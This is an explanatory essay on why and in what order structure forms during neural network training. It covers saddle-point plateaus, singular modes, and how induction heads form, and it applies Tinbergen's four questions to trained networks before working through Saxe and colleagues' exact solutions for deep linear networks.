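# How Training Dynamics Explain Why Neural Network Structure Forms, and in What Order

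## What training does to a network, and the terms needed

A neural network is a mathematical function with very many adjustable values, called weights. Engineers choose the general form of the function, the examples it will process and a procedure for changing the weights, but not what each weight ends up doing. Yet researchers find organised parts in trained networks, such as units that respond to one kind of image, or groups of components that together copy a name from earlier in a text. Researchers study training dynamics to try to explain why such parts form, and why they form in a particular order.

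Suppose an attention head, a small component of a language model, helps the model continue passages that have occurred before. If "Mrs Dursley" appears early in a text, the head makes "Dursley" more likely the next time "Mrs" comes up. Researchers could study how the head works by switching it off, seeing that the model gets worse at repeated passages, and working out which other parts the head depends on. They could also look at copies of the model from earlier in training, and find that no head does this job in the earliest copies but several do a little later. Even a complete account of how the head works would not explain why training built it, or why at that point. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider, 2025) described the mechanism of such heads as relatively well understood, but not when and why they form.

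### Weights, loss and gradient descent

Training needs a measure of error. The loss is a single number that is large when the network's outputs are far from the targets in the training data. For a language model the target is the next token (a word or piece of a word), and the loss is high when the model gives a low probability to the token that actually came next. The gradient of the loss lists, for every weight, how fast the loss would change if that weight alone increased slightly. Gradient descent moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats:

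θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η ∇L(θ(t))

Here θ stands for all the weights together, L for the loss, ∇L for its gradient and η for the step size. The weights usually start at small random values, and in practice each step uses only a batch of examples, so the path is somewhat noisy. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a "learning mechanics" modelled on physics, points out that anyone training a network can record every weight and every gradient. The process is still hard to analyse because millions or billions of weights change at once, and each one's gradient depends on the others.

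Theorists often replace the training steps with smooth motion. As the step size shrinks towards zero, the weights follow the differential equation dθ/dt = −∇L(θ), called gradient flow. For some simple networks, theorists can solve this equation exactly, which gives the weights at any time. Real training takes finite, noisy steps, so researchers still need to check results about gradient flow against real runs.

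When nobody can solve the equation, researchers can still study the path by saving checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at chosen moments, and examining each one as if it were a finished network. The spacing of the checkpoints limits what they can see. Aoyama and colleagues wanted to watch heads like the one above appear, and judged that Pythia was the only public family of models with early enough checkpoints. Another family, OLMo, had a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, but the first came after 4 billion tokens, which was probably too late to see the heads appear. For their own small models, they saved 30 checkpoints over a run of 1 billion tokens, the first after 250,000 tokens.

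### Plateaus and saddle points

Loss curves do not always fall evenly. A plateau is a stretch of training in which the loss hardly moves, and a steep drop often follows it. The smallest example needs only two weights. Take a network with one input, one hidden unit and one output. It multiplies the input by a, then by b. If the correct output for an input of 1 is also 1, the loss is

L(a, b) = (1 − ab)²

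Any pair with ab = 1 brings the loss to zero. The slope with respect to a is −2b(1 − ab), and the slope with respect to b is −2a(1 − ab), so each weight's slope contains the other weight as a factor. At a = b = 0 both slopes are zero, so gradient descent that started exactly there would never move, although the loss is 1 and could be 0. The point is not a minimum, because the loss falls when a and b increase together. The loss rises when one increases and the other decreases. Such a point is called a saddle point because the surface around it curves down in one direction and up in another, like a horse's saddle.

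Small random weights start training close to a saddle point, though rarely exactly on one. With a = b = 0.01 at the start and a step size of 0.05, the loss changes as follows.

| Step | 0 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.68 | 0.15 | below 0.01 |

Both weights grew by about 10% at each of the first 20 steps, but their product was still too small to affect the loss. The loss then dropped without any change in the data or the step size. A sudden improvement therefore does not need a sudden cause, so researchers who find a structure appearing abruptly between two checkpoints cannot assume that something sudden caused it.

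Larger networks have many saddle points. In *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) analysed deep linear networks, which apply several layers of weights with no nonlinear step between them. In the setting they studied, every point where the gradient is zero is either a saddle or a best possible solution. Training can stall near a saddle for a long time, but there is no worse minimum where it could get stuck permanently.

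### Singular modes and rank

To describe what a network learns after each plateau, we need to divide the task into parts. For linear networks, the singular value decomposition does this. The table below adapts an example that *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) used to model how children learn about living things. The network receives the name of an item and should produce the item's properties.

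| | Canary | Salmon | Oak | Rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grows | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Moves | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Has roots | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Flies | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Swims | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Has bark | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Has petals | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The singular value decomposition writes any such table as a sum of simple patterns. Each pattern, or singular mode, pairs one set of scores for the items with one set of scores for the properties, and has a strength, its singular value. In symbols the table equals the sum of s·u·vᵀ over the modes, where v scores the items, u scores the properties and s is the strength. This table has four modes:

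| Strength | Items | Properties that go with them |
|---|---|---|
| 2.65 | all four alike | "grows" strongly, the rest weakly |
| 1.73 | canary and salmon against oak and rose | moves, flies, swims against roots, bark, petals |
| 1 | canary against salmon | flies against swims |
| 1 | oak against rose | bark against petals |

A mode links a group of inputs to a group of properties. The mode that separates animals from plants is stronger than the one that separates canary from salmon because it accounts for more entries in the table.

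Adding the modes back one at a time shows what each contributes. The strongest mode alone gives every item the same values: 1 for "grows", 0.5 for "moves" and 0.25 for "flies". Adding the animal-plant mode corrects the value for "moves" to 1 for the canary and the salmon and 0 for the oak. The canary and the salmon remain identical, with 0.5 for both "flies" and "swims", until the third mode is added.

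The rank of a table, or matrix, is the number of modes with a strength above zero. The full table has rank four, and the version that does not distinguish a canary from a salmon has rank two. A linear network's whole effect on its input is also a matrix with its own modes and rank, so a researcher can check which of the four distinctions the network has acquired at any checkpoint. The researcher does this by comparing the network's matrix with the input-output correlation matrix of the data. Each entry in the correlation matrix is the product of one output value and one input value, summed over all examples. When every item has its own input unit and appears once, the correlation matrix is the table above.

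### Attention heads, circuits and ablation

Language models are nonlinear, and researchers study different kinds of parts in them. Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a list of numbers for every position in the text, and its components, arranged in layers, read from these lists and add to them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of networks, describes the lists as a shared channel through which the components exchange information.

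An attention head is the component that moves information between positions. From each list it computes a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at the current position with the keys at that position and earlier ones, and turns the results into weights that add up to one. It then adds the weighted sum of the values to the current position's list. When a position receives a large weight, researchers say the head attends to it.

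A circuit is a set of such parts, with the connections between them, that together carry out one computation. To test whether a behaviour depends on a circuit, researchers use ablation: they remove the parts, or blank them out, and measure how much worse the behaviour gets. Setting a head's contribution to zero can disturb later layers that normally receive something from it, so many studies substitute its average value. Researchers also need a control, because removing almost anything from a network does some damage. In *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026), for example, the control was a set of heads chosen at random from outside the 300 that scored highest on the behaviour. The converse test keeps the circuit and replaces everything outside it. Barez and colleagues note that small circuits rarely pass both tests, and that a circuit typically accounts for 60 to 80% of the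 variation in a behaviour.

### The induction head

The head that the two researchers were studying is an induction head. Its job is easiest to see on a sequence of the form A B … A, where the model should predict B. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, describe a circuit of two heads in different layers:

1. At the position of B, a head in an earlier layer attends to the previous token and adds a record of it to B's list. That list now contains both "this is B" and "A came just before".
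2. At the second A, the induction head's query matches keys that contain "A came just before". The head therefore attends to B, the token that followed A last time.
3. The head copies B's identity into the list at the current position, which raises the probability of B as the next token.

Step 2 depends on step 1, so an ordinary transformer with a single layer does not form induction heads. The rule works for any A and B, including pairs that never occurred in the training data. Researchers therefore identify induction heads by showing the model a sequence of random tokens twice in a row and measuring how strongly each head, during the second copy, attends to the token that followed the current one in the first copy.

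The rule can also make predictions worse. Olsson and colleagues tracked a model's predictions on the opening of *Harry Potter* while its induction heads formed. The model became much better at completing "The Dursleys", which occurs several times, but worse at predicting the first appearance of "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

Induction heads contribute to in-context learning, the improvement in a model's predictions as it receives more of a text, but how much they contribute depends on the model. Olsson and colleagues found by ablation that induction heads produced almost all in-context learning in small attention-only transformers, but they had no ablations for their largest models. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) ran a narrower test, which measured how much better each of several models predicts a random block of tokens the second time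 it appears. Ablating a model's five strongest induction heads removed between 3.6% and 63.7% of that gain. So even for the best-studied circuit in language models, researchers know more about how the parts work than about how much they contribute.

### Two kinds of explanation

The researcher who switched the head off was working towards a circuit account, which explains how identified parts of a finished network compute a behaviour. Her colleague wanted a historical (or, as philosophers also call it, etiological) explanation, which explains a structure by the training that produced it. *Position* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026), which argues that a science of AI must study training, contrasts the questions "what computations does this model perform?" and "why did these computations develop?" In Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves*, Naomi Saphra, who co-wrote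 *Position*, makes the same distinction between how a model works and why it works that way.

Studying only the final model can reveal little about how an attention head developed. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) found that many function vector heads, whose output encodes the task illustrated by a few examples in the prompt, started as induction heads and changed their mechanism later in training. Someone with only the final weights could describe the current mechanism correctly and have no reason to suspect the earlier one. Ablation has the same limit. As Barez and colleagues observe, removing an induction head from the final model shows that the behaviour depends on that head in the final model, but not that the head's formation gave the model the ability.

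Researchers support historical explanations with four kinds of evidence. The first is exact theory, in which they solve the equations of training, as Saxe and colleagues did for deep linear networks. The solutions show why an order of learning must follow from the data and the starting weights, but the networks are much simpler than those in use. The second is derivations for particular circuits, which are closer to the structures researchers want to explain. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) describes the training of a small transformer with 19 quantities, three of which make up the induction head. When the researchers let only those three vary, the head formed in much the same way.

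Researchers can observe even large language models across checkpoints. Olsson and colleagues found that induction heads formed between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, with no scheduled change in the training settings that could have triggered their formation. Two things that appear in the same window may still have a common cause, so the strongest test is to change the training and see how the structure changes. In *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025), ordinary training produced 12 strong induction heads among a model's 128 heads, all of which formed early and suddenly. A modified training procedure that reduced copying produced one, which formed gradually over 1,800 steps.

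## Four kinds of why-question about a trained network

Biologists have long distinguished between different kinds of "why" question. In 1961, the evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr divided causes into proximate and ultimate ones. Two years later, Niko Tinbergen, who studied animal behaviour, listed four questions that a full explanation should answer. Some researchers now apply these classifications to AI systems. Neither fits a trained network exactly, because training combines some functions of animal development with some functions of natural selection.

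### Mayr's causes and Tinbergen's questions

Mayr asked why a warbler at his summer place in New Hampshire started to fly south on the night of 25 August, and gave four answers:

- Warblers eat insects, so the bird would have starved there in winter.
- The species had acquired, over its evolution, genes that make it respond to certain signals by migrating.
- The days had become short enough to make the bird ready to leave.
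- A cold air mass passed over the area that day.

Short days and cold air are proximate causes, which act on the bird directly. Mayr called the lack of winter food and the inherited disposition ultimate causes, because they shaped the species over many generations of natural selection. He thought biologists had often argued about a cause when one side meant the proximate cause and the other the ultimate one (Laland, Sterelny and colleagues, 2011, *Cause and Effect in Biology Revisited*). Brown (2020), in *Proximate Versus Ultimate Causation and Evo-Devo*, describes the distinction as a central organising principle of evolutionary research.

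Tinbergen's list appeared in *On aims and methods of ethology* (1963), an attempt to define the biological study of behaviour. According to Taborsky (2014), in *Tribute to Tinbergen*, he took three problems from the biologist Julian Huxley and added development. In current wording, the questions are:

- **Mechanism:** what produces the behaviour now?
- **Development:** how did this individual come to have it?
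- **Function:** how does it help the animal to survive and reproduce?
- **Evolution:** how did it arise over the history of the species?

Biologists usually count mechanism and development as proximate, and function and evolution as ultimate. This grouping is imperfect because, as *Proximate and ultimate causes* (Haig, 2013) argues, biologists use Mayr's terms for two different distinctions. One separates immediate causes from historical ones, and the other separates mechanisms from adaptive functions. How a young bird learned its song is a historical question, but the answer need not mention the song's function. Avoiding starvation in winter is a function of migration, but identifying that function doesn't explain how migration evolved. Haig recommended that biologists give up the term "ultimate cause".

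The ambiguity affects how we classify a historical explanation of a circuit. Such an explanation is about past events, so it belongs with evolution under Haig's first distinction. But those events all happened to one network, so it answers the question about development on Tinbergen's list.

Tinbergen's questions also overlap, so they work better as a checklist than as separate categories. Taborsky points out that survival value is one of the things that drive evolution, and that development has its own mechanisms and its own effects on survival. Tinbergen knew this, and called his classification "pragmatic rather than logical".

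### The questions applied to machines

In *Machine behaviour* (2019), Rahwan, Cebrian and colleagues proposed studying AI systems much as biologists study animals, and adapted the four questions to do so. They classified them as how or why questions, and by whether they take a static or dynamic view.

| | Static view | Dynamic view |
|---|---|---|
| How? | Mechanism | Development |
| Why? | Function | Evolution |

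The mechanism behind a poker program's move might be the way it evaluates possible continuations of the game. Development covers the engineers' design choices, the training data and the machine's own experience. Function depends on people. A trading strategy that makes money spreads because its developers take it to new employers or rivals work out how to imitate it. For evolution, Rahwan and colleagues point to reused technology. Early choices in microprocessor design still influence computers, much as the structure of the human hand reflects its origin in a fish's fin.

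He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) applied the four questions to interpreting neural networks. Like Rahwan and colleagues, they put architecture, the general form of a network, under development, but they put incentives under evolution rather than function. The boundary between function and evolution is hard to draw because the same commercial pressure can explain both what a system is for and why later systems resemble it.

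Most of the paper by He and colleagues concerns a different scheme, the three levels of analysis proposed by the neuroscientist David Marr. Their example is a cash register, which adds numbers at the computational level. At the algorithmic level, it might add the last digits first and carry when the sum exceeds ten. At the level of implementation, it consists of gears or silicon. An induction head also fits this scheme easily. It predicts repetitions, it does so by finding an earlier occurrence and copying what followed, and particular attention heads carry this out. But all three descriptions would be true of the same network regardless of its history, so Marr's levels mostly subdivide Tinbergen's question about mechanism.

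That question has received the most attention. He et al. judged that research on networks had concentrated on implementation. Two years later, Simon et al. wrote that the field had generally prioritized describing the mechanisms in trained networks over explaining how and why those mechanisms form.

### Four answers for the induction head

| Question | Answer | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
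| Mechanism | Two heads in different layers together find and copy what followed the current token last time. | Ablation, and tests on repeated random tokens |
| Development | Gradient descent formed the head from random weights, during a short part of training. | Checkpoints, altered training, exact theory |
| Function | The head improves predictions where a text repeats itself. | Losses on repeated and on new passages, with and without the head |
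| Evolution | Engineers kept and copied an architecture with several layers of attention, in which such heads can form. | Comparisons of architectures, and the records of their design |

The answer about evolution is the least certain. Engineers designed the transformer in 2017 for machine translation, several years before anyone described induction heads, so they cannot have chosen the architecture to get them. Induction heads may still have helped transformers spread, if they were part of the reason transformers predicted text better than older designs. To test that, researchers would have to separate the heads' contribution from other possible sources of the advantage, such as how quickly transformers train on parallel hardware.

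The answers also concern different objects. Answers about mechanism and development describe a head in one particular model. Answers about evolution, as Rahwan and colleagues use the word, describe designs and code that many models share. For example, an architecture with several layers makes induction heads possible, but it contains none before training starts.

### Training as development and as evolution

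As a process, training is development rather than natural selection, because gradient descent changes a single set of weights. Natural selection requires a population whose members differ, inherit their differences and leave unequal numbers of offspring.

The equations can look alike, which makes the comparison with evolution tempting. In 1979 the geneticist Russell Lande showed that, under some simplifying assumptions, selection changes the average traits of a population by

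Δz̄ = G ∇ ln W̄

Here z̄ lists the average traits, W̄ is the average fitness and G is a matrix that describes the heritable variation in the population. Selection moves the average traits in a direction that raises fitness, as gradient descent moves weights in a direction that lowers the loss. But if the whole population is genetically identical, G is zero and selection changes nothing. Gradient descent doesn't need variation, so it would still raise both weights of the earlier two-weight network, whereas selection among a hundred identical copies of that network would leave the weights unchanged.

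Training is closer to evolution in what it explains. A warbler develops from genes that selection has already fitted to the seasons, whereas a language model's random starting weights contain nothing about language. The architecture makes some solutions easier to learn than others, but the fit between an induction head and the repetitions in real text arises during training. To explain why a structure suits its surroundings, a researcher would look mainly at the history of the species for an animal, but at the training of the individual network for a language model.

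Selection does occur around training, in cases where there are variants and some of them leave descendants. For example, engineers often run the same training with several settings and keep the best result, and evolutionary algorithms randomly change copies of the weights and keep the copies that perform better.

The succession of architectures is a reasonable counterpart to the evolution of a species, since engineers copy code, modify it and keep what works. Rahwan and colleagues note that the two differ greatly, because algorithms have designers with an aim and a software update can spread one change to millions of cars at once.

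Fine-tuning, in which engineers train an existing model further on new data, has no close parallel in animals. The new model inherits the old model's trained weights, as if a bird hatched already knowing the songs its parent had learned. An induction head in a fine-tuned model may therefore be the parent's head, slightly altered. Tinbergen, quoted by Taborsky, recommended comparing species to find out whether a similarity came from common descent or convergent evolution. Researchers comparing models should make the same distinction, counting ten models fine-tuned from one parent as a single case of induction heads forming, and counting models separately if each started from its own random weights.

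### Whether the loss is an ultimate cause

Each step of gradient descent uses only the slope of the loss at the current weights, so the benefit of a finished circuit cannot affect that step before the circuit exists. Saying that a circuit formed because it lowers the loss therefore gets the order wrong, if taken literally. For example, the network with two weights never leaves its saddle point if it starts exactly there, because the slope there is zero, no matter how much leaving would lower the loss.

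The philosopher Robert Cummins raised the same objection about organs. In a passage quoted in *Functional Analysis and Etiology*, he argued that what the heart does is causally irrelevant to its presence, since a structure has to be there before it can do anything. The usual reply is that animals have hearts today because earlier hearts pumped blood, which helped their owners survive.

Earlier versions of the same part of a network can play the role that earlier hearts play in explaining a heart. When the two weights a and b start slightly above zero, each grows because the other already has a small value, so the weak effect at one step helps to cause the stronger effect at the next. This version of the reply works only if the unfinished structure already affects the loss. An induction head, for example, depends on a record that another head leaves, and that record may be of little use until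 something reads it. Saying that a structure forms "because it lowers the loss" therefore doesn't explain the hardest part, which is how the first small changes came to lower it.

The loss function is a cause in a more ordinary sense, because training with a different one would have produced different weights. But it affects the weights only through the updates, so citing it identifies something all the gradient steps had in common, not a second cause in addition to them.

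A related complaint about ultimate explanations in biology is that they do not identify causes, because biologists usually infer them from what a trait is good for without investigating the lineage. The same complaint applies to researchers who see that a finished circuit is useful and conclude that its usefulness explains why it formed. They have less excuse than biologists, because they can save checkpoints or rerun training.

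The neuroscientists Nancy Kanwisher, Meenakshi Khosla and Katharina Dobs proposed in 2023 that neural networks could help explain why brains work as they do. If networks optimised for a task share a property with people who perform it, the property may exist because it suits the task. This comparison requires only finished networks, so it can support a claim about function but does not show which parts formed first or how one made another possible.

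### Whether a circuit can have a function

So far "function" has meant a useful effect, but philosophers disagree about whether that is enough. Millikan's *Biofunctions* opens with dictionary definitions that include the action for which something is particularly fitted, an assigned duty and an occupation or role. Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander both defended the selected-effects view, on which the function of a part is the effect for which selection favoured it in the past. The philosopher Larry Wright had earlier reduced the idea to two conditions. The function of X is Z if

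1. Z results from X's being there, and
2. X is there because it does Z.

A heart pumps blood and also makes a noise. Only the pumping helped animals with hearts to survive, so on this view only the pumping is its function. The view also explains how a part can malfunction, since a heart that has stopped pumping is still supposed to pump. For Cummins, a part's function is what it contributes to some capacity of the whole system, whatever the part's history, and this is the kind of function that ablation measures.

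On a strict reading of the selected-effects view, circuits formed by gradient descent have no functions, because no population of earlier circuits reproduced. The philosopher Justin Garson has defended a broader version that also counts cases in which an individual retains some of its parts and loses others, as a growing brain does with the connections between its cells. Many networks meet something like this condition because engineers train them with weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step:

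θ(t+1) = (1 − ηλ) θ(t) − η ∇L(θ(t))

The number λ sets the strength of the decay. If the weights eventually settle, the shrinking and the gradient must cancel, so ∇L = −λθ. Shrinking any nonzero weight a little would then raise the loss. The weight stays where it is because it helps to keep the loss down, which is close to Wright's second condition. This is an idealisation, since most large training runs stop before the weights settle. Without weight decay the argument fails, because a useless weight can stay at its starting value.

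Training also makes it possible to determine which of a part's effects explains its presence. Suppose a researcher divides the loss into the part that comes from repeated passages and the part that comes from all other text. The gradient divides in the same way:

−∇L = −∇L(repeated) − ∇L(other)

At each step, the researcher can calculate how far each kind of text pushed the head's weights towards their final values. Biologists have no comparable record for any organ. If nearly all of the push came from repeated passages, then the head formed because it predicts repetitions. Its mistaken preference for "Dursley" after "Mrs", where the book has "Potter", is a by-product, like the noise of the heart.

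Heads that change what they do during training are harder cases. Many of the function vector heads that Yin and Steinhardt studied began as induction heads, so a selected-effects theorist has to decide how far back to look. One proposal in the philosophy of biology is to count only recent selection. Such a head's function would then be to encode the task, and its earlier copying would be part of its history. Whether that history adds anything for someone who already knows the mechanism is a separate dispute.

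### Which biological objections carry over

The most influential criticism of Mayr's distinction concerns feedback. Laland, Sterelny and colleagues argue that bird migration made the distinction look simpler than it is, because the seasons do not change in response to the birds. Peacocks' tails, by contrast, evolved because peahens preferred certain tails, and the preferences evolved along with the tails. Earthworms change the soil they live in, and the changed soil then affects which earthworms survive. Laland and colleagues describe such cases as reciprocal causation, in which a trait helps produce the conditions that select for it.

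A language model trained on a fixed collection of text resembles the migrating bird, since nothing the model does alters the text. A system that learns by acting resembles the earthworm. Rahwan and colleagues give the example of a trading program that learns from its own past actions and the market's response to them. Which comparison fits also depends on what one is trying to explain. Even when the text is fixed, the gradient for a single head depends on what all the other heads are doing at the time. The two heads of an induction circuit are therefore like the peacock's tail and the peahen's preference, and an explanation that treats one as a fixed background for the other will be incomplete.

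Some biologists think the distinction holds despite feedback. Dickins and Barton (2013), in *Reciprocal causation and the proximate–ultimate distinction*, reply that Laland and colleagues rely on the distinction themselves to make their case. It also applies to networks. How a trading program chooses its next trade is a different question from how it came to choose that way, even if feedback complicated its training.

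A second criticism matters more for the study of training. *More on how and why* (Laland, Odling-Smee and colleagues, 2012) accepts that the distinction has explanatory value, but argues that its adoption led many biologists to treat development as irrelevant to evolution. Some variants arise more easily than others, so selection alone may not explain why unrelated animals end up alike. For example, different populations of African cichlid fish have evolved strikingly similar traits. Biologists have taken this as evidence of the power of natural selection, but part of the similarity may come from the fishes' shared developmental system.

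The corresponding mistake about networks would be to assume that the data alone explain the result because training finds whatever lowers the loss. Induction heads appear in many separately trained transformers. This could be because text is full of repetitions, or because gradient descent from small random weights reaches this solution more easily than others that would predict the text equally well. Researchers cannot tell which from the finished models alone. They can separate the two explanations most clearly in networks simple enough for them to calculate the effects of the data and of the starting weights.

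## Why a deep linear network learns strong patterns first

Deep linear networks are simple enough that, in 2013, Saxe and colleagues could derive how long one with a single hidden layer takes to learn each singular mode of its training data. When the weights start small, the time is roughly inversely proportional to the mode's strength, so the network learns strong patterns first. A linear network with no hidden layer, trained on the same data, can learn all the modes together. The order therefore depends on the data, the starting weights and the network's depth together.

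### The training equations

The network multiplies an input x by a matrix W₁, which gives the activity of the hidden units, and multiplies the result by a second matrix W₂:

ŷ = W₂W₁x

W₂W₁ is a single matrix, so one layer could compute the same function. With enough hidden units, the extra layer changes only how the network learns that function.

The loss is half the squared difference between output and target, summed over the training examples. Under gradient flow the weights follow

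τ dW₁/dt = W₂ᵀ(C − W₂W₁K)

τ dW₂/dt = (C − W₂W₁K)W₁ᵀ

Here C is the input-output correlation matrix, K is the input correlation matrix, and τ is a time constant that grows as the step size shrinks. Each layer's equation contains the other layer's weights as a factor, as in the network with two weights. The equations depend on the training examples only through C and K, so two datasets with the same correlations would train the network identically.

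Saxe and colleagues then assumed whitened inputs, which are uncorrelated and vary equally. Engineers often transform their data to meet this condition, and the table of living things already meets it because each item has its own input unit. With whitened inputs, K is the identity matrix, so the expression in brackets becomes C − W₂W₁, the difference between the table the network should learn and the one it currently computes.

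### From individual weights to modes

These equations are still hard to solve because every weight affects every other. They become simpler when we describe the weights by the patterns in the data that they respond to. Mode i of the matrix C has an input pattern vᵢ, an output pattern uᵢ and a strength sᵢ. For each mode, define two lists with one entry per hidden unit:

- aᵢ = W₁vᵢ records how strongly the input pattern drives each hidden unit.
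- bᵢ = W₂ᵀuᵢ records how strongly each hidden unit drives the output pattern.

The dot product aᵢ·bᵢ, which multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the results, is the strength that the network currently gives to mode i. Training should bring it to sᵢ. In these terms the equations become

τ daᵢ/dt = (sᵢ − aᵢ·bᵢ) bᵢ − Σ (aᵢ·bⱼ) bⱼ

τ dbᵢ/dt = (sᵢ − aᵢ·bᵢ) aᵢ − Σ (bᵢ·aⱼ) aⱼ

where each sum runs over all the other modes j.

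Saxe and colleagues call the effect of the first term "cooperation". While the network's version of a mode is too weak, aᵢ and bᵢ each grow in the direction of the other. The two lists increase in magnitude and become more alike, which increases their dot product.

The sums describe competition between different modes. Suppose the hidden units that respond to the animal-plant pattern also drive the output pattern that separates flying from swimming. This would raise the value of "flies" and lower the value of "swims" for every animal, which is right for the canary but wrong for the salmon. The dot product aᵢ·bⱼ measures this crosstalk, and gradient descent reduces it by making the lists of different modes more nearly perpendicular.

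### Starting weights that separate the modes

Competition between modes makes the equations hard to solve for arbitrary starting weights, so Saxe and colleagues chose starting weights for which the modes don't compete. They gave each mode its own direction r among the hidden units, at right angles to every other mode's direction, and set both of the mode's lists to multiples of r. In the simplest case, each mode has its own hidden unit.

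All the dot products between different modes are then zero, so the competition terms vanish. The remaining terms can change the length of a mode's lists but not their direction, so the modes stay separate throughout training. These weight settings form an invariant manifold, which is a set that gradient flow never leaves once it is there. Training would not normally start on this manifold, because choosing such weights requires knowing the modes of the data in advance.

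Each mode now needs only two numbers, the length a of its input list and the length b of its output list:

τ da/dt = b(s − ab)

τ db/dt = a(s − ab)

This is the two-weight network again, with s as the target in place of 1. The squares a² and b² always change at the same rate, 2ab(s − ab)/τ, so the difference between them never changes. If a and b start equal, they remain equal. The strength of the mode, u = ab, then follows

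τ du/dt = (a² + b²)(s − u) = 2u(s − u)

Learning is slow at the start because u is small, and slow at the end because s − u is small. To solve the equation, collect the terms in u on one side and integrate from the starting strength u₀:

t = (τ/2s) ln[ u(s − u₀) / (u₀(s − u)) ]

Solving for u gives the strength at any time:

u(t) = s e^(2st/τ) / (e^(2st/τ) − 1 + s/u₀)

This is a sigmoid, or S-shaped, curve. While u is small, it is approximately u₀e^(2st/τ), so the mode grows exponentially at a rate proportional to its strength s.

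The formula also fits the earlier run of the two-weight network reasonably well, although that run used finite steps. With u₀ = 0.0001 and τ equal to 10 steps, the formula predicts that the product ab reaches 0.5 after about 46 steps. In the run, ab reached 0.5 between steps 40 and 50.

### A worked example

Take three modes with strengths 3, 1 and 0.5, all starting at u₀ = 0.001, and set τ = 1. Putting u = s/2 into the equation for t gives the time at which a mode reaches half its final strength:

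t = (1/2s) ln((s − u₀)/u₀)

The results are about 1.33, 3.45 and 6.21. The next table gives each mode's strength as a percentage of its final value.

| Time | Strength 3 | Strength 1 | Strength 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| 1 | 12% | 0.7% | 0.5% |
| 2 | 98% | 5% | 1.5% |
| 3 | 100% | 29% | 4% |
| 4 | 100% | 75% | 10% |
| 6 | 100% | 99% | 45% |
| 8 | 100% | 100% | 86% |

When the strongest mode reaches half its final value, the mode of strength 1 has reached only about 1.4% of its own. Yet the strongest mode started at the smallest fraction of its final value, 0.03% compared with 0.2% for the weakest. It overtakes the others because it has a higher exponential growth rate, so the difference compounds.

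The half-learning times are only roughly inversely proportional to the strengths. The mode of strength 1 takes 2.6 times as long to get halfway as the mode of strength 3, rather than three times as long, because the stronger mode has further to grow from the same starting value. The logarithm in the formula accounts for this extra growth.

Smaller starting weights make the stages more distinct. With u₀ at one millionth, the half-learning times rise to 2.49, 6.91 and 13.12, but the climb from 10% to 90% of the final value takes no longer. For the mode of strength 1, it still takes 2.2. Saxe and colleagues later showed that the climb's share of training time approaches zero as the starting strength approaches zero.

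### The same data without a hidden layer

To see what depth contributes, remove the hidden layer and train a single matrix W on the same whitened data. The training equation is now τ dW/dt = C − W, and each mode follows

τ du/dt = s − u

u(t) = s(1 − e^(−t/τ)) + u₀e^(−t/τ)

Starting from zero, the network learns a fraction 1 − e^(−t/τ) of each mode by time t. This fraction does not depend on s, so all three modes in the example reach half their final strength at about t = 0.69. The strongest mode gains more per unit of time, but its final strength is larger by the same proportion.

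The two equations differ by the factor 2u. In the network with a hidden layer, the gradient for W₁ passes through W₂, so a mode that W₂ barely transmits produces almost no change in W₁. Every gain in one layer speeds up learning in the other. The one-layer network has no such feedback, so progress on a mode does not speed up further progress.

Both networks end with the same matrix, so we cannot tell from what they compute after training that one of them learned the modes in sequence.

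This comparison depends on whitening. *Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks* (Jarvis, Klein and colleagues, 2026) gives the one-layer solution for inputs that vary by different amounts. In that solution, each mode approaches its final value at a rate set by δ, the amount of variation in its input pattern. A one-layer network can therefore also learn modes in a particular order, but that order depends on how much each input pattern varies, not on how strongly it predicts the outputs.

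With a hidden layer, the strength s sets the rate instead, provided that the inputs vary along the same patterns as the input-output modes. For example, one mode might have s = 2 and δ = 1, and another s = 1 and δ = 4. With one layer, the half-learning times are 0.69 for the first mode and 0.17 for the second. With a hidden layer and a starting strength of 0.001, they are about 1.90 and 2.76, so the stronger mode is now learned first.

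Jarvis and colleagues used this contrast to study how a language might change as each generation learns it from the last. They trained a network for a limited time, used its outputs as the targets for a new network, and repeated the process. One-layer networks lose part of every mode in each generation, until nothing of the original language remains. Networks with a hidden layer can keep the strong modes while the weak ones fade. If training in the worked example stopped at time 2, the network with a hidden layer would pass on 98% of the strongest mode and 1.5% of the weakest, while the one-layer network would pass on about 86% of each.

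### Simulations from random weights

The exact solution requires specially chosen starting weights, so Saxe and colleagues checked it against networks that started from small random ones. Their training set had 32 items, represented by inputs at right angles to each other, and each item had 1,000 output features. To generate a feature, they assigned a value at the root of a five-level binary tree and passed it down to the items at the ends of the branches, with a 10% chance of flipping it on each branch. Items on neighbouring branches therefore shared more features.

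The researchers trained a linear network with 32 hidden units, and a nonlinear one whose units applied the tanh function, which is almost linear for small values and levels off for large ones. They plotted seven modes, ranging from the strongest to the 31st, and compared each with the formula. The formula's sigmoid curves approximated both networks reasonably well, but both learned somewhat later than predicted. The researchers measured this delay in half-learning times over 100 random starts and attributed it to competition between modes and to the nonlinearity.

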